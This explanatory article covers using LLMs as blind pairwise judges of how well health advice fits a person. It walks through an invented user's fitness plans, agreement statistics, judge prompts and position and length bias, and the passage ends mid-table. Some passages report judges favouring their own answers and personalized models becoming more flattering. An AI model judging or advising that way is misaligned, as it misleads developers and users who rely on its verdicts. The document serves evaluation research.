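# Strong LLMs as blind pairwise judges of personalization in health advice

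## What is an LLM judge, and what is it asked to decide about health advice?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that rates or compares texts, usually ones written by other models. Researchers give it a request, one or more answers and criteria for a good answer, and it returns a score or picks a winner, often with a written reason. Builders of health assistants use such judges to test personalization, meaning how well advice fits one person's measurements, conditions, habits, limits and wishes. A typical test shows the judge two anonymous pieces of advice and asks which suits the person better. The test is cheap enough to run on thousands of pairs. Evidence is mixed on whether the judge's choices match those of dietitians, clinicians or the users themselves.

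### A case with no answer key

Marta, an invented user, is 46, works at a desk and wants to get fitter. Her watch shows that she sleeps about five and a half hours a night. Seven weeks ago she sprained a knee ligament, and the knee still aches on stairs. She asks a health app for a 12-week plan, and two systems each write one.

The generic plan has her running three times a week from the first Monday, building up to 10 kilometres, and recommends seven to nine hours of sleep. It doesn't mention her knee. The fitted plan starts with cycling, swimming and strength exercises for the leg. It delays running until at least week seven, and includes it then only if stairs no longer hurt. It also moves her bedtime fifteen minutes earlier every two weeks and replaces the workout with a walk after a very short night.

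Most readers will prefer the fitted plan, but there is no answer key to mark it against. Rowing might do as well as cycling, and a sensible coach might deal with the sleep before any exercise. *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) points out that a reference answer to an open-ended medical question is not the only valid one. Older automatic scores such as ROUGE and BLEU work badly here because they count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text. If the running in Marta's fitted plan were moved from week seven to week one, the plan would be much worse but would still share nearly every word with the original.

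The remaining option is for qualified people to read the plans, which is slow. The evaluation in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025), which tested a team of LLM agents that answer questions about a user's health and wearable data, took more than 7,000 human annotations and 1,120 hours of work. Experts supplied 559 of those hours, about fourteen full working weeks for one system. A developer who then changes the system has new answers to evaluate. *RubricsTree* (Heydari and Metwally, 2026) describes physicians' annotation of personal health agents as reliable but costly, and LLM judges as scalable but subjective, inconsistent and "sometimes clinically misaligned".

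### Three ways to put the question

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees Marta's record and both plans, then picks the better plan or declares a tie. This suits a developer who must choose between two systems. But it doesn't measure how good either plan is, so a plan can win even when both are dangerous. The number of pairings also grows quickly, from 15 for six systems to 190 for twenty.

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one plan at a time and gives it a number on a scale. In *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored 50 pieces of sleep advice from 1 to 5, with access to each participant's wearable record and the scientific evidence. The mean score for scientific correctness was 4.74, and 98% of the scores were 4 or 5, which leaves little room to separate two decent plans. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and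 Chatbot Arena*, the paper that gave LLM-as-a-judge its name, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) also warned that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

A pass-or-fail check is narrower and tests whether one plan contains a defined fault, such as prescribing running while the knee still hurts. Heydari and Metwally's RubricsTree consists of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria of this sort. A plan can pass all of them and still be dull or badly matched to Marta in a way the criteria don't cover.

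The consequences of a judge's error also depend on the format, according to *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026). A wrong score misstates quality, a wrong pairwise verdict points the developer to the wrong system, and a wrong check either misses harm or raises a false alarm.

Health researchers have mostly used LLM judges to score each response on its own. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found this pointwise scoring in 42 of 49 studies and pairwise comparison in 7. Much of what researchers know about LLM judges in health therefore comes from a different task than choosing between Marta's two plans.

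### What "better" can mean

Ask which of Marta's plans is better and the question could be about any of four things.

One quality is fit, meaning whether Marta's knee and sleep change what the plan has her do. Another is medical correctness, since a plan could fit her knee and still falsely claim that a magnesium tablet repairs ligaments. Safety is a separate quality because advice that is correct for most adults can hurt a particular one. Running three times a week is a reasonable way to get in shape, but it is a poor idea for someone with a seven-week-old sprain. The last quality is how likely Marta is to follow the plan. If she hates swimming pools, she may give up on a plan that has her swim after the second week, even if it is fitted, correct and safe.

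Carefully designed evaluations score personalization separately from other qualities of the advice. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), clinicians rated a health agent separately on context, personalization, justifiability, relevance and harm. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) lists personal relevance, feasibility, evidence and predicted health impact as separate criteria, with safety flags apart from these. In the sleep study, the same advice scored 4.74 for correctness and 4.34 for how well it suited the participant, with 98% of cases scoring 4 or 5 for correctness and 84% for fit. These are Claude's own ratings, so they show that the judge's scores for fit and correctness differ, but not that either is right.

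Lai, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Strategies for Large Language Model-Based Models in Exercise and Health Coaching*, describe a fragmented field without a standard evaluation framework. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, sorted the criteria in 134 health studies into eight kinds, including factuality, completeness, safety and utility. None of the eight measures how well advice fits the person; the closest is relevance to the question, the context or the clinical task. More seriously, none of the 49 studies in the smaller review by Li, Akhtar and colleagues assessed whether the judge takes the patient's context into account, which is most of what a judge of personalization has to do.

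The chance that someone will follow the advice is the hardest of the four to judge from the text alone. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, 632 participants compared messages from an AI coach with messages written by human experts, and 68% preferred the AI coach's. Two behavioural scientists who did not know the source of the messages also rated the AI's higher for perceived effectiveness, 4.4 against 2.8 out of 5. These results are good evidence of what people like and what experts expect to work, but they don't show whether anyone walked more. An LLM judge provides even less direct evidence, since it can only predict what people would prefer or what experts would expect to work.

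### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test a judge by having people decide the same cases and counting how often the verdicts match. The resulting percentage is simple but easy to misread. Suppose 100 users like Marta each have a generic plan and a fitted plan, and a health coach and an LLM judge each pick the better plan for every user, with no ties.

| | Coach picks fitted | Coach picks generic | Total |
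|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picks fitted | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Judge picks generic | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 80 pairs out of 100. But each of them favours the fitted plan 80% of the time, and two raters who picked at random at that rate would agree fairly often anyway: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, the usual chance-corrected measure, takes the observed agreement p_o and the agreement expected by chance p_e, and asks how much of the available room above chance the raters filled:

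κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Landis and Koch's widely quoted scale labels 0.375 "fair", though according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that their cut-offs were arbitrary. The correction for chance is needed because a judge that always picked the fitted plan, without reading either one, would also agree with the coach on 80 pairs, but its kappa would be 0.

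Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most cases. When one answer is much more common than the other, expected chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) report that two raters agreed about antisocial personality disorder in 17 of 19 patients (89%), but their kappa was only 0.44. They favour Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of verdicts that the two raters give to one of the answers. AC1 for those 19 patients is 0.87. For Marta's table, q is 0.8, so chance agreement is 0.32 and AC1 is (0.80 − 0.32) / 0.68, or about 0.71.

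The same hundred verdicts give 80% raw agreement, an AC1 of 0.71 and a kappa of 0.375. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) cautions against reading AC1 and kappa on the same scale, or applying the Landis and Koch bands to AC1. The two measures coincide when verdicts split evenly. With 40 joint votes for each plan and 20 disagreements, both are 0.60. Tests of personalization will often be lopsided, because the fitted plan ought to win most of the time. Some researchers then drop kappa, as in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), which reports raw agreement and AC1 for deliberately skewed validation sets. But the judge that never reads the plans gets an AC1 of 0.76, higher than the judge in the table, so it is safest for a study to print the table itself.

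The natural benchmark for a judge's agreement with experts is expert-expert agreement, the rate at which qualified people agree with one another on the same items. If two health coaches agree with each other on 82 of the 100 pairs, a judge that agrees with a coach on 80 is doing about as well as anyone could ask, but the same score would be poor if the coaches agreed on 95.

### The first large test

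Zheng and colleagues used that measure in 2023. They built two collections of human preferences. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding but not health. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors put one question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. On MT-Bench, the researchers compared GPT-4's verdicts on answers from six models with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. GPT-4 was then among the strongest models.

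When both judges named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. These figures made the method respectable, but they exclude ties. With ties counted, they drop to 66% and 63%, against 33% for guessing. The ties include every case in which GPT-4 reversed its verdict when the two answers were swapped. On the first part of the questions, the 85% is based on 859 of 1,343 votes. Agreement also rose with the gap between the competing models, from about 70% for close pairs to nearly 100% for lopsided ones. A judge that easily separates Marta's generic plan from her fitted one may therefore do much worse with two fitted plans. Zheng and colleagues noted that they had largely neglected safety and had combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single verdict.

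Agreement on MT-Bench has changed little with newer judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models from early 2026, and found 79% to 85% agreement excluding ties, but kappas of 0.38 to 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but this cannot explain all of it, because with three possible verdicts and a one-in-three chance of matching, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the difference probably arises because the kappas appear to include the ties that the percentages exclude.

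In their comparison across benchmarks, agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench rose only from 83% with GPT-4o (2024) to 85% with Claude Opus 4.6 (2026). On JudgeBench, whose items have an objectively correct answer, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.88. Judges have become much better at identifying the correct answer but only slightly better at predicting which answer people prefer, perhaps because people disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can match them. Judging Marta's plans requires both abilities.

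Researchers have since tested the method in expert fields, including medicine. Li and colleagues reviewed 134 studies, and in the 13 health studies they examined, agreement between LLM judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96%.

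## How is a blind pairwise comparison of health advice set up?

A developer might want to know whether a health app's model gives better advice when it can read the user's record. Marta's two plans would be one pair among several hundred, and the developer has to produce and judge every pair in the same way. Most of the work is ruling out reasons other than access to the record why one plan might win.

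### Preparing the pairs

The developer starts by choosing users and requests. A generic plan may suit a healthy 30-year-old nearly as well as a personalized one, so the sample needs people like Marta, whose circumstances call for different advice. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) accounted for this when testing health and financial advice. They used Reddit posts to produce questions anyone might ask, then had people with professional experience in each field invent clients of low, medium and high vulnerability.

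Each arm then answers every request. The arms should differ only in the feature under test, so both of Marta's plans should come from the same model with the same instructions, and only the fitted arm should get her record. If the fitted plan came from a newer model, it might win for that reason alone. In *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories*, both arms had the same language model, wearable history and plan structure, and only one received simulated projections of the user's health.

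The plans should also match in length, tone and layout, because a judge may prefer the longer or tidier one. It is easiest to give both arms the same word limit and headings. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests dealing with length afterwards, either by telling the judge to penalize padding or by cutting the longer answer to 120% of the shorter one's length. Cutting is a bad idea for health advice because warnings often come at the end. Marta's fitted plan, for example, could lose the sentence that allows running only if stairs no longer hurt.

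Next, a program removes anything that identifies an arm but isn't part of the advice, such as a product name, or a standard greeting or sign-off that only one system uses. It must leave the advice unchanged, even where the advice reveals the arm. A sentence about Marta's knee shows which plan was written using her record, but the developer wants that sentence judged. The judge can therefore often tell which arm produced a plan even after the arm's name is removed.

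The program then shuffles the plans, labels them A and B, and saves a key to the labels. It can toss a coin for each pair or balance the positions exactly. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a test of when AI companions should use what they remember about a user, balanced them exactly, putting the baseline answer first in 40 of the 80 pairs for each model. With coin tosses, the baseline would have come first at least 45 times or at most 35 times in about three tests out of ten.

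### A prompt for Marta's plans

The judge then receives a prompt like this one:

```
Compare two 12-week fitness plans written for the same person.

REQUEST
"I want to get fitter. Can you give me a 12-week plan?"

The record describes a 46-year-old woman with a desk job. She sleeps about 5.5 hours a night, according to her watch data. She sprained a knee ligament 7 weeks ago, and the knee still aches on stairs.

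PLAN A
[text of one plan]

PLAN B
[text of the other plan]

QUESTION
Which plan fits this person better? Look at whether the facts in
the record sensibly change what the plan has her do. Give no
credit for merely mentioning a fact. Penalize a plan for any
claim about her that the record contradicts or does not support.
Ignore length, layout and order.

ANSWER
Give your reasons in at most three sentences, naming the facts
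that decided it. Then write one last line:
VERDICT: A, VERDICT: B or VERDICT: TIE
```

The judge is given the request because a plan can handle Marta's knee perfectly and still miss what she asked for, for example by concentrating on weight loss. The judge should also get the same record as the fitted arm. If the judge's record included a heart condition that was missing from both arms' inputs, the judge would mark both plans down for an omission that neither arm could have avoided.

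The question covers only fit, so a developer concerned about medical errors must check for them separately. The wording of the question largely determines what counts as personalized. The last sentence, about length, layout and order, is easy to add, and *Before Bringing It Up* gave its judges a similar instruction to disregard position and length. Judges may not fully follow such an instruction, so the developer also matches the plans' lengths and shuffles their order.

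The judge gives its reasons before its verdict because a language model writes its answer from left to right, so only reasons written first can influence its choice. The developer can also check these reasons. If the judge keeps choosing fitted plans because they sound "warmer", it is not applying the criteria. However, the stated reasons may not be what determined the choice.

The judge can declare a tie, so it doesn't have to pick a winner when it can't distinguish the answers. Judges differ in how often they use this option. On the same 400 pairs in *Before Bringing It Up*, GPT-6 Pro declared a tie on 42% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 21%.

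### What the record lets a judge check

A third plan for Marta might begin, "Your watch shows that you sleep well, so we can train hard from the start." This sounds attentive, but it is false. A judge without her record can't know this. It can judge only whether the advice sounds personal, so it might well prefer this plan to one that makes no claims about her.

Raters who can't see a user's data can't check whether advice covers the important parts of it. *Toward Personalized Sleep Guidance from Wearable Data Using Language Models* gives an example, although its raters were people who scored each answer separately. In one round, five medical students rated 90 pieces of guidance from the study's own small model without seeing the wearable records. They gave an average of 4.96 out of 5 for whether the summary "clearly presents all important sleep data needed", even though they could not know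 what the important data were. They also gave every section 5.00 for consistency, but without the records they could only judge whether the guidance contradicted itself.

In a later round, five physicians and medical students with access to the records rated three systems on 30 cases. The outputs appeared in random order under anonymous labels, and two raters assessed each one. The researchers added two items to the original 16. One, data accuracy, covered whether every value, date and change in the text matched the record. The other, use of the data, covered whether the interpretations and the reasons for the advice were based on the record.

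| Mean rating out of 5 | GPT Health | Larger fine-tuned model | Study's small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original items | 4.65 | 4.69 | 4.87 |
| Accuracy of the data | 4.08 | 4.67 | 4.98 |
| Use made of the data | 4.43 | 4.28 | 4.88 |

GPT Health and the larger fine-tuned model score almost the same on the original items, so those items would have been little help to a developer choosing between them. The two models are 0.59 points apart on data accuracy, and GPT Health scores higher on use of the data. The raters belonged to the research team whose model scored highest, so the anonymous labels mattered. The two rounds used different cases and systems, so comparing them doesn't show how much the same raters would have changed their scores after seeing the record.

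Advice can cite a person's data accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. In the same study, 99% of the numbers GPT-5.6 Sol stated appeared in the participants' records. But it told a 69-year-old woman who slept too little to allow more time for sleep, although her record showed that she already spent about 70 minutes more in bed than asleep. Most of that waking time came after she had first fallen asleep, so the advice addressed the wrong problem. A judge without her record would find the advice sensible, and a judge that only checked the numbers against the record would also miss the mistake.

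LLM judges respond to information about the user. Kempermann and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 rate the safety of the same answers on a seven-point scale, with and without the client's profile. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") without the profile, but with it they scored 5 to 6 for low-vulnerability clients and about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for high-vulnerability ones. The researchers did not formally validate o3's ratings against human ratings, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

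*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) is the closest test for pairwise verdicts. It used 1,881 vague questions, such as "Is coffee good for you?" Language models wrote plausible details about the person asking, such as having high blood pressure. Five other models judged each pair of competing models. Without the details, the judges' majority vote favoured Gemini 1.5 Flash over GPT-4o by 53% to 39%. When the judges saw the details, but the two competitors did not, GPT-4o won by 54% to 46%. Average agreement among the judges rose from 68% to 78%, and fewer of their reasons concerned style.

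Human raters, however, preferred Gemini either way, by 49% to 40% without the details and by 51% to 41% with them, on fewer than a hundred questions each time. Malaviya and colleagues think that model judges check the stated details one by one, which magnifies small differences between answers. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may weigh details more sensibly. Still, the result suggests that a record can make judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people.

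### From one verdict to a result

A program reads the last line of the judge's answer and uses the key to look up which arm the letter stands for. It should count and report any unreadable answers, because they may be more common for one kind of plan. A mistake in the key is worse, since it can credit wins to the wrong arm without any visible error. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compared research proposals written by language models, guarded against one such mistake. Its judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw all 1,200 pairs in both orders, and a program confirmed each time that the two texts had swapped places. Gemini had written none of the proposals, so it could not favour its own work.

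A single verdict per pair is unreliable, so researchers usually repeat the judgement. The first repeat should swap the order of the plans. If the judge picks the fitted plan both times, the developer can count a win. If it picks whichever plan is labelled A both times, its verdict is following position, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends calling the pair a tie or sending it to a human. *What Proves You Wrong* reports such pairs separately and leaves them out of the ranking. Counting these pairs as ties pulls the win rate towards 50%, unlike excluding them.

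Every repeat should be a separate call to the model, containing one pair and no earlier verdicts. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) studied judges that rate a whole shuffled batch at once. Its statistical model of their ratings needs terms for the influence of earlier items in the batch, a cold start, and differences between whole batches. The paper also distinguishes stability from validity. Repeating a comparison does not correct a judge's misunderstanding of what fit means.

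Running a second judge model is a better test of whether the result depends on the choice of judge. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of personalized emotional support, used three judges. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 66% to 76% of response pairs, and on 82% to 91% when neither called a tie. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether to call a tie.

The last step is to add up the verdicts across users. If each of 300 users has one pair, and two judges compare it in both orders, the developer has 1,200 verdicts. The repeats make the verdict on each pair steadier, but the sample is still 300 users.

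### Two published set-ups

The simpler of two recent designs comes from *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, March 2026). The researchers tested whether language models become more flattering when they have information about the user. In one part, nine models answered 250 personal questions from Reddit, once from the question alone and once with an invented persona that combined details such as age, job and personality at random. All answers were to be around 250 words.

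The judge was GPT-4o-mini, already an old and small model by then. The researchers set its temperature to 0, so it always chose the most likely next word and its verdicts stayed nearly constant from run to run. It received the two answers in random order and had to reply with a single letter, without giving reasons or declaring a tie. Each prompt covered one narrow quality. Averaged over the nine models, the judge rated the personalized answer more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs, more tentative in 70%, and more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%.

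GPT-4o-mini made these verdicts without seeing the persona. That is reasonable for a question about tone, which a judge can answer from the text. It would not work for Marta, because a judge asked which answer was "better fitted" instead of "more validating" would have to guess who she is. Randomizing the order of the answers also gave less protection than judging each pair in both orders. It stops a preference for the first answer from favouring one arm on average, but because each pair was judged only once, nobody can tell which verdicts depended on the order.

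Kelley and Riedl also ran a control that health researchers could use. A persona adds about a hundred words to the prompt, and the added length alone might change the answer. To test this, they replaced the persona with a description of Washington, D.C. of similar length in a debating task with one of the models. The judge found the answers with this text more open to the user's view in 46% to 50% of pairs, about the rate expected by chance, compared with 79% to 85% for answers with a real persona. In Marta's case, the generic arm could receive a neutral passage as long as her record.

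*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, October 2026) has the more elaborate design. It concerns tutoring, where students with different invented profiles may want a proof, a worked example or a series of hints. The judge, GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off, read the student's profile and played that student while choosing between two answers.

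Swapping the order of two answers ordinarily swaps their labels too, because the answer that moves to first place becomes answer A. Puech and colleagues separated order from label by showing each pair in both orders and, within each order, labelling the answers both ways, so the first answer was sometimes B. They sampled four replies to each of the four resulting prompts, for 16 choices per pair. All of the almost ten million replies were valid letters.

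To combine the choices, they turned each prompt's replies into log-odds, a scale on which 0 means no preference. If n of the four replies favour the fitted plan, the score for that prompt is

log[(n + ½) / (4 − n + ½)]

The added halves keep the score finite when all four replies agree. Suppose Marta's fitted plan gets 4 votes out of 4 under both labels when it comes first, but 3 and 2 when it comes second. The four scores are 2.20, 2.20, 0.85 and 0. Their mean is 1.31, which converts back to a probability of 0.79 in favour of the fitted plan. Winning all 16 votes would give only 0.90, so the method can't be used to distinguish a strong preference from an overwhelming one.

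Separating the two effects showed that position mattered more than the label. Depending on the group of students, the judge favored the first answer by 0.24 to 0.48 on the log-odds scale and the answer labeled A by 0.13 to 0.23. If two answers were equally good, the largest position effect would give the first one about 62% of the votes, and the largest label effect would give A about 56%. Averaging the four prompts cancels both constant effects, but order can still affect individual pairs in ways that averaging doesn't remove.

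Two of the researchers also judged 204 of the pairs, using the same profiles and without seeing the model's choices. GPT-6 Luna agreed with one 74% of the time and the other 73%, and the two researchers agreed with each other 70% of the time. Two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, did no better than Luna. The human comparison is limited because neither researcher was a student of the kind described and one of them had written the profiles. The stakes are also lower for teaching style than for advice about a healing knee, where one of the two answers may do harm. The test design would carry over to health advice unchanged, but agreement would have to be measured again with health coaches or clinicians.

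## What do blinding and random order remove, and what do they leave?

Suppose a judge picks the fitted plan in 66% of several hundred pairs like Marta's. The developer has hidden the systems' names and shuffled the order. Hiding the names keeps the judge from favoring a system for its reputation, such as a company's newest model. Shuffling keeps the judge's tendency to pick the first answer from helping the same arm every time. But the judge still has that tendency, and the plans still differ in length, layout and style. The true preference rate may be higher or lower than 66%, and the developer can work out part of the error.

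### The arithmetic of position bias

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it stands in the prompt. A simple model shows what it does to a win rate. In a share b of cases, the judge picks the first plan whatever the plans contain. In the rest it decides on content, and prefers the fitted plan with probability w. Under random order, the fitted plan comes first in half of the cases that position decides, so its expected win rate is

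(1 − b)w + b/2

With w = 0.70 and b = 0.20, the fitted plan wins 0.56 + 0.10, or 66%, of cases. If it always came first, it would win every case that position decides and reach 76%. If it always came second, it would win 56%.

Random order removes that tilt, but the position-driven verdicts stay in the data. They act like coin tosses and pull the result toward 50% by b(w − ½), here 4 points. Two equally good arms still each win half the time on average, but a real advantage looks smaller. If the judge sees each pair only once, the developer can't tell how much smaller, because a judge with no position bias and a true preference of 66% would produce the same figure.

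Judging each pair in both orders settles this, but takes twice as many judgments. Out of 100 pairs, the judge in the example picks the fitted plan in both orders 56 times, the generic plan in both orders 24 times, and whichever plan comes first 20 times. Those 20 reversals reveal b. Counting them as ties, worth half a win each, gives the fitted plan 66% again, and leaving them out gives it 56 of 80, or 70%.

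Some reversals come from random variation in the judge's choices rather than from position bias. A judge that picks the fitted plan with probability p, independently each time, reverses itself on 2p(1 − p) of pairs, which is never more than half. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used this ceiling to test four older open-weight judges. The judges reversed themselves on 55.4% of pairs, and Gemma 2 did so on 78.8%, which random variation alone can't explain. When the rate is below the ceiling, the direction of the reversals helps distinguish the two causes. Random variation leads a judge to choose the first-placed plan in both orders about as often as the second-placed plan, while position bias makes one of these patterns more common.

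The model also wrongly treats b as the same for every pair. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) tested six small judges on pairs of school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. After a swap, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 96% of the pairs furthest apart in the ranking, but on only 66% of the closest pairs.

This affects what a developer should do with reversals. Suppose 60 of the 100 pairs are clear, with no position bias and a true preference of 80% for the fitted plan. The other 40 are close, with a true preference of 55%, and position decides half of their verdicts. The overall preference is still 70%, and position still decides 20% of cases. But counting reversals as ties now gives 69%, and leaving them out gives 74%, because clear pairs make up a larger share of those that remain. Neither treatment is always right, so it is best to report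 both figures and the number of reversals.

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about reversals on close pairs, since these do little damage to an overall ranking. Across their judges and two collections of texts, consistency on distant pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with ranking accuracy. For consistency on all pairs, the correlation was 0.56 and not statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer comparing generic plans with personalized ones, but less so for someone comparing two versions of a good health coach, because most of those pairs will be close.

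### How biased are current judges?

Norman and colleagues showed their 21 judges the MT-Bench pairs in both orders and measured how much one position's share of wins differed from 50%. In the simple model, ignoring ties, that difference equals b/2, so doubling it gives b. The last two columns below apply the model to a true preference of 70%.

| Judge | Measured departure from 50% | Implied b | Win rate in random order | Win rate if the fitted plan always has the favoured place |
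|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points | 1% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 points | 8% | 68% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points | 17% | 67% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 points | 19% | 66% | 76% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points | 38% | 62% | 82% |

Two developers with identical plans could therefore report 70% and 62% because one used Claude Opus 4.6 and the other Qwen 3 8B. Using a strong model helps, but strong models also differ considerably from one another. Norman and colleagues turned off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, and GPT-5.4 might do better with it on. Newer models can still have position bias, as GPT-6 Luna did in Puech and colleagues' tutoring test.

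*Large Language Models Are Not Fair Evaluators* (Peiyi Wang and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to the problem of reversals. Norman and colleagues report that judges in earlier studies reversed themselves on 25% to 50% of pairs. Median rates were lower in their own tests, at 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 13% on MT-Bench to 38% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed themselves less often on the harder set.

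Low rates of order flips on general questions may not hold for subtler comparisons. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising inside chatbot answers, eight judges failed the swap test on 31% of decisions on average, and the best of them failed on 24%. The length of a 12-week plan may add to the difficulty. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of pairs in one collection of long texts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the rates for three small judges ranged from 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76% for Llama 3 8B. These are mostly weak judges, so their rates are better evidence of the risk of choosing a cheaper model than of how the best models of late 2026 perform. None of these comparisons was about health advice, though Pakull and colleagues' audit measured order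 flips on clinical text.

A developer also can't look up which position a judge favours, because the same model can favour different positions on different material. On 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict went to the first answer 21 times. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared summaries, and its verdict depended on the order for 329 pairs. It chose the second text in both orders on 273 of those pairs and the first on 27. In Brocai and Becker's tests, GPT-5.4-mini's order-dependent verdicts favoured the first text 97% of the time on the school readings and 3% of the time on student essays.

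The size of the bias is just as hard to predict from another task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points from 50% on MT-Bench. On the summaries in *BayesJudge*, its verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs, and it chose the second text both times in 794 of them. A correction estimated on another task could therefore make the result worse, so developers need to judge their own pairs in both orders.

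Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picks the first plan is perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B had the worst position bias of Norman and colleagues' 21 judges, yet its test-retest reliability was 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time.

### What the text still gives away

Judges can still see how long each plan is when the names are hidden, but length seems to matter less than it did. Norman and colleagues report that in studies from around 2023, style and length accounted for 20% to 40% of the variation in verdicts. In their own tests, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was practically zero (below 0.011) for all 21 judges. They warn that they used only one set of judging instructions. A near-zero correlation across ready-made answers can also hide a bias toward length, if the longer answers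 happened to be slightly worse and the judges chose them just as often anyway. A more direct check is to pad one of Marta's plans with harmless general advice and see whether the judges start to prefer it to the original.

Matching the plans' lengths removes most of this worry, but it can also remove part of what the developer wants to measure. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, studied "vibe-testing", in which people try models on their own tasks and go by how well the answers suit them. They automated this for programming by having LLM judges choose answers from the perspective of four invented users. One pair of models was GPT-5.1, which tended to give short solutions, and GPT-OSS-20B, which wrote at length like a tutor. On standard programming questions, GPT-5.1 won 3% of comparisons for a beginner and 91% for an advanced developer.

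Some of that swing may be real personalization, since a beginner can use explanations that an expert would skip. Marta might want a single page for the fridge door, while another user wants the reason behind every exercise. If every answer must be 600 words, the test can't show which arm better fits its length to the user. A developer should match lengths when testing whether the record improves the exercises or the sleep advice, and let them vary when the system is supposed to adapt its length to the user.

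There is less evidence on formatting and fluency. Awuni and colleagues found that general similarity in meaning and style didn't predict the verdicts, but their measure doesn't isolate headings, bullet points or cautious wording, which a health app's house style would change. Giving both plans the same headings does little to remove differences in fluency, and asking another model to rewrite both in one voice might alter the advice.

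### Does a judge favour its own kind?

A judge may also prefer text that resembles its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery and colleagues reported that models could pick out their own news summaries and tended to rate them higher. Blinding does not prevent this. However, a strong model's answers may be better, in which case it is right to choose them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compared the judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality. It identified text style as one factor that influences the preference remaining after accounting for quality.

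Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a stricter control. Earlier studies had counted it as self-preference when a judge voted for its own answer over a rival's better one. Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, the errors come from misjudging hard questions rather than from favoring its own answers.

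Across 37,448 pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. On one of the news collections that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 was 18 points less likely to vote for its own poor summary than for another model's. The effect remained in some larger models. Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Most of these judges are old, so the method applies better in 2026 than the numbers do.

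Newer models show strong biases both for and against their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between their own answers and equally good ones by other models, in both orders. They measured the bias as how often each model picked its own answer, minus how often it picked a designated answer when none of the answers was its own.

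| Judge | Picks its own answer in both orders | Picks another model's designated answer in both orders | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +31 points |
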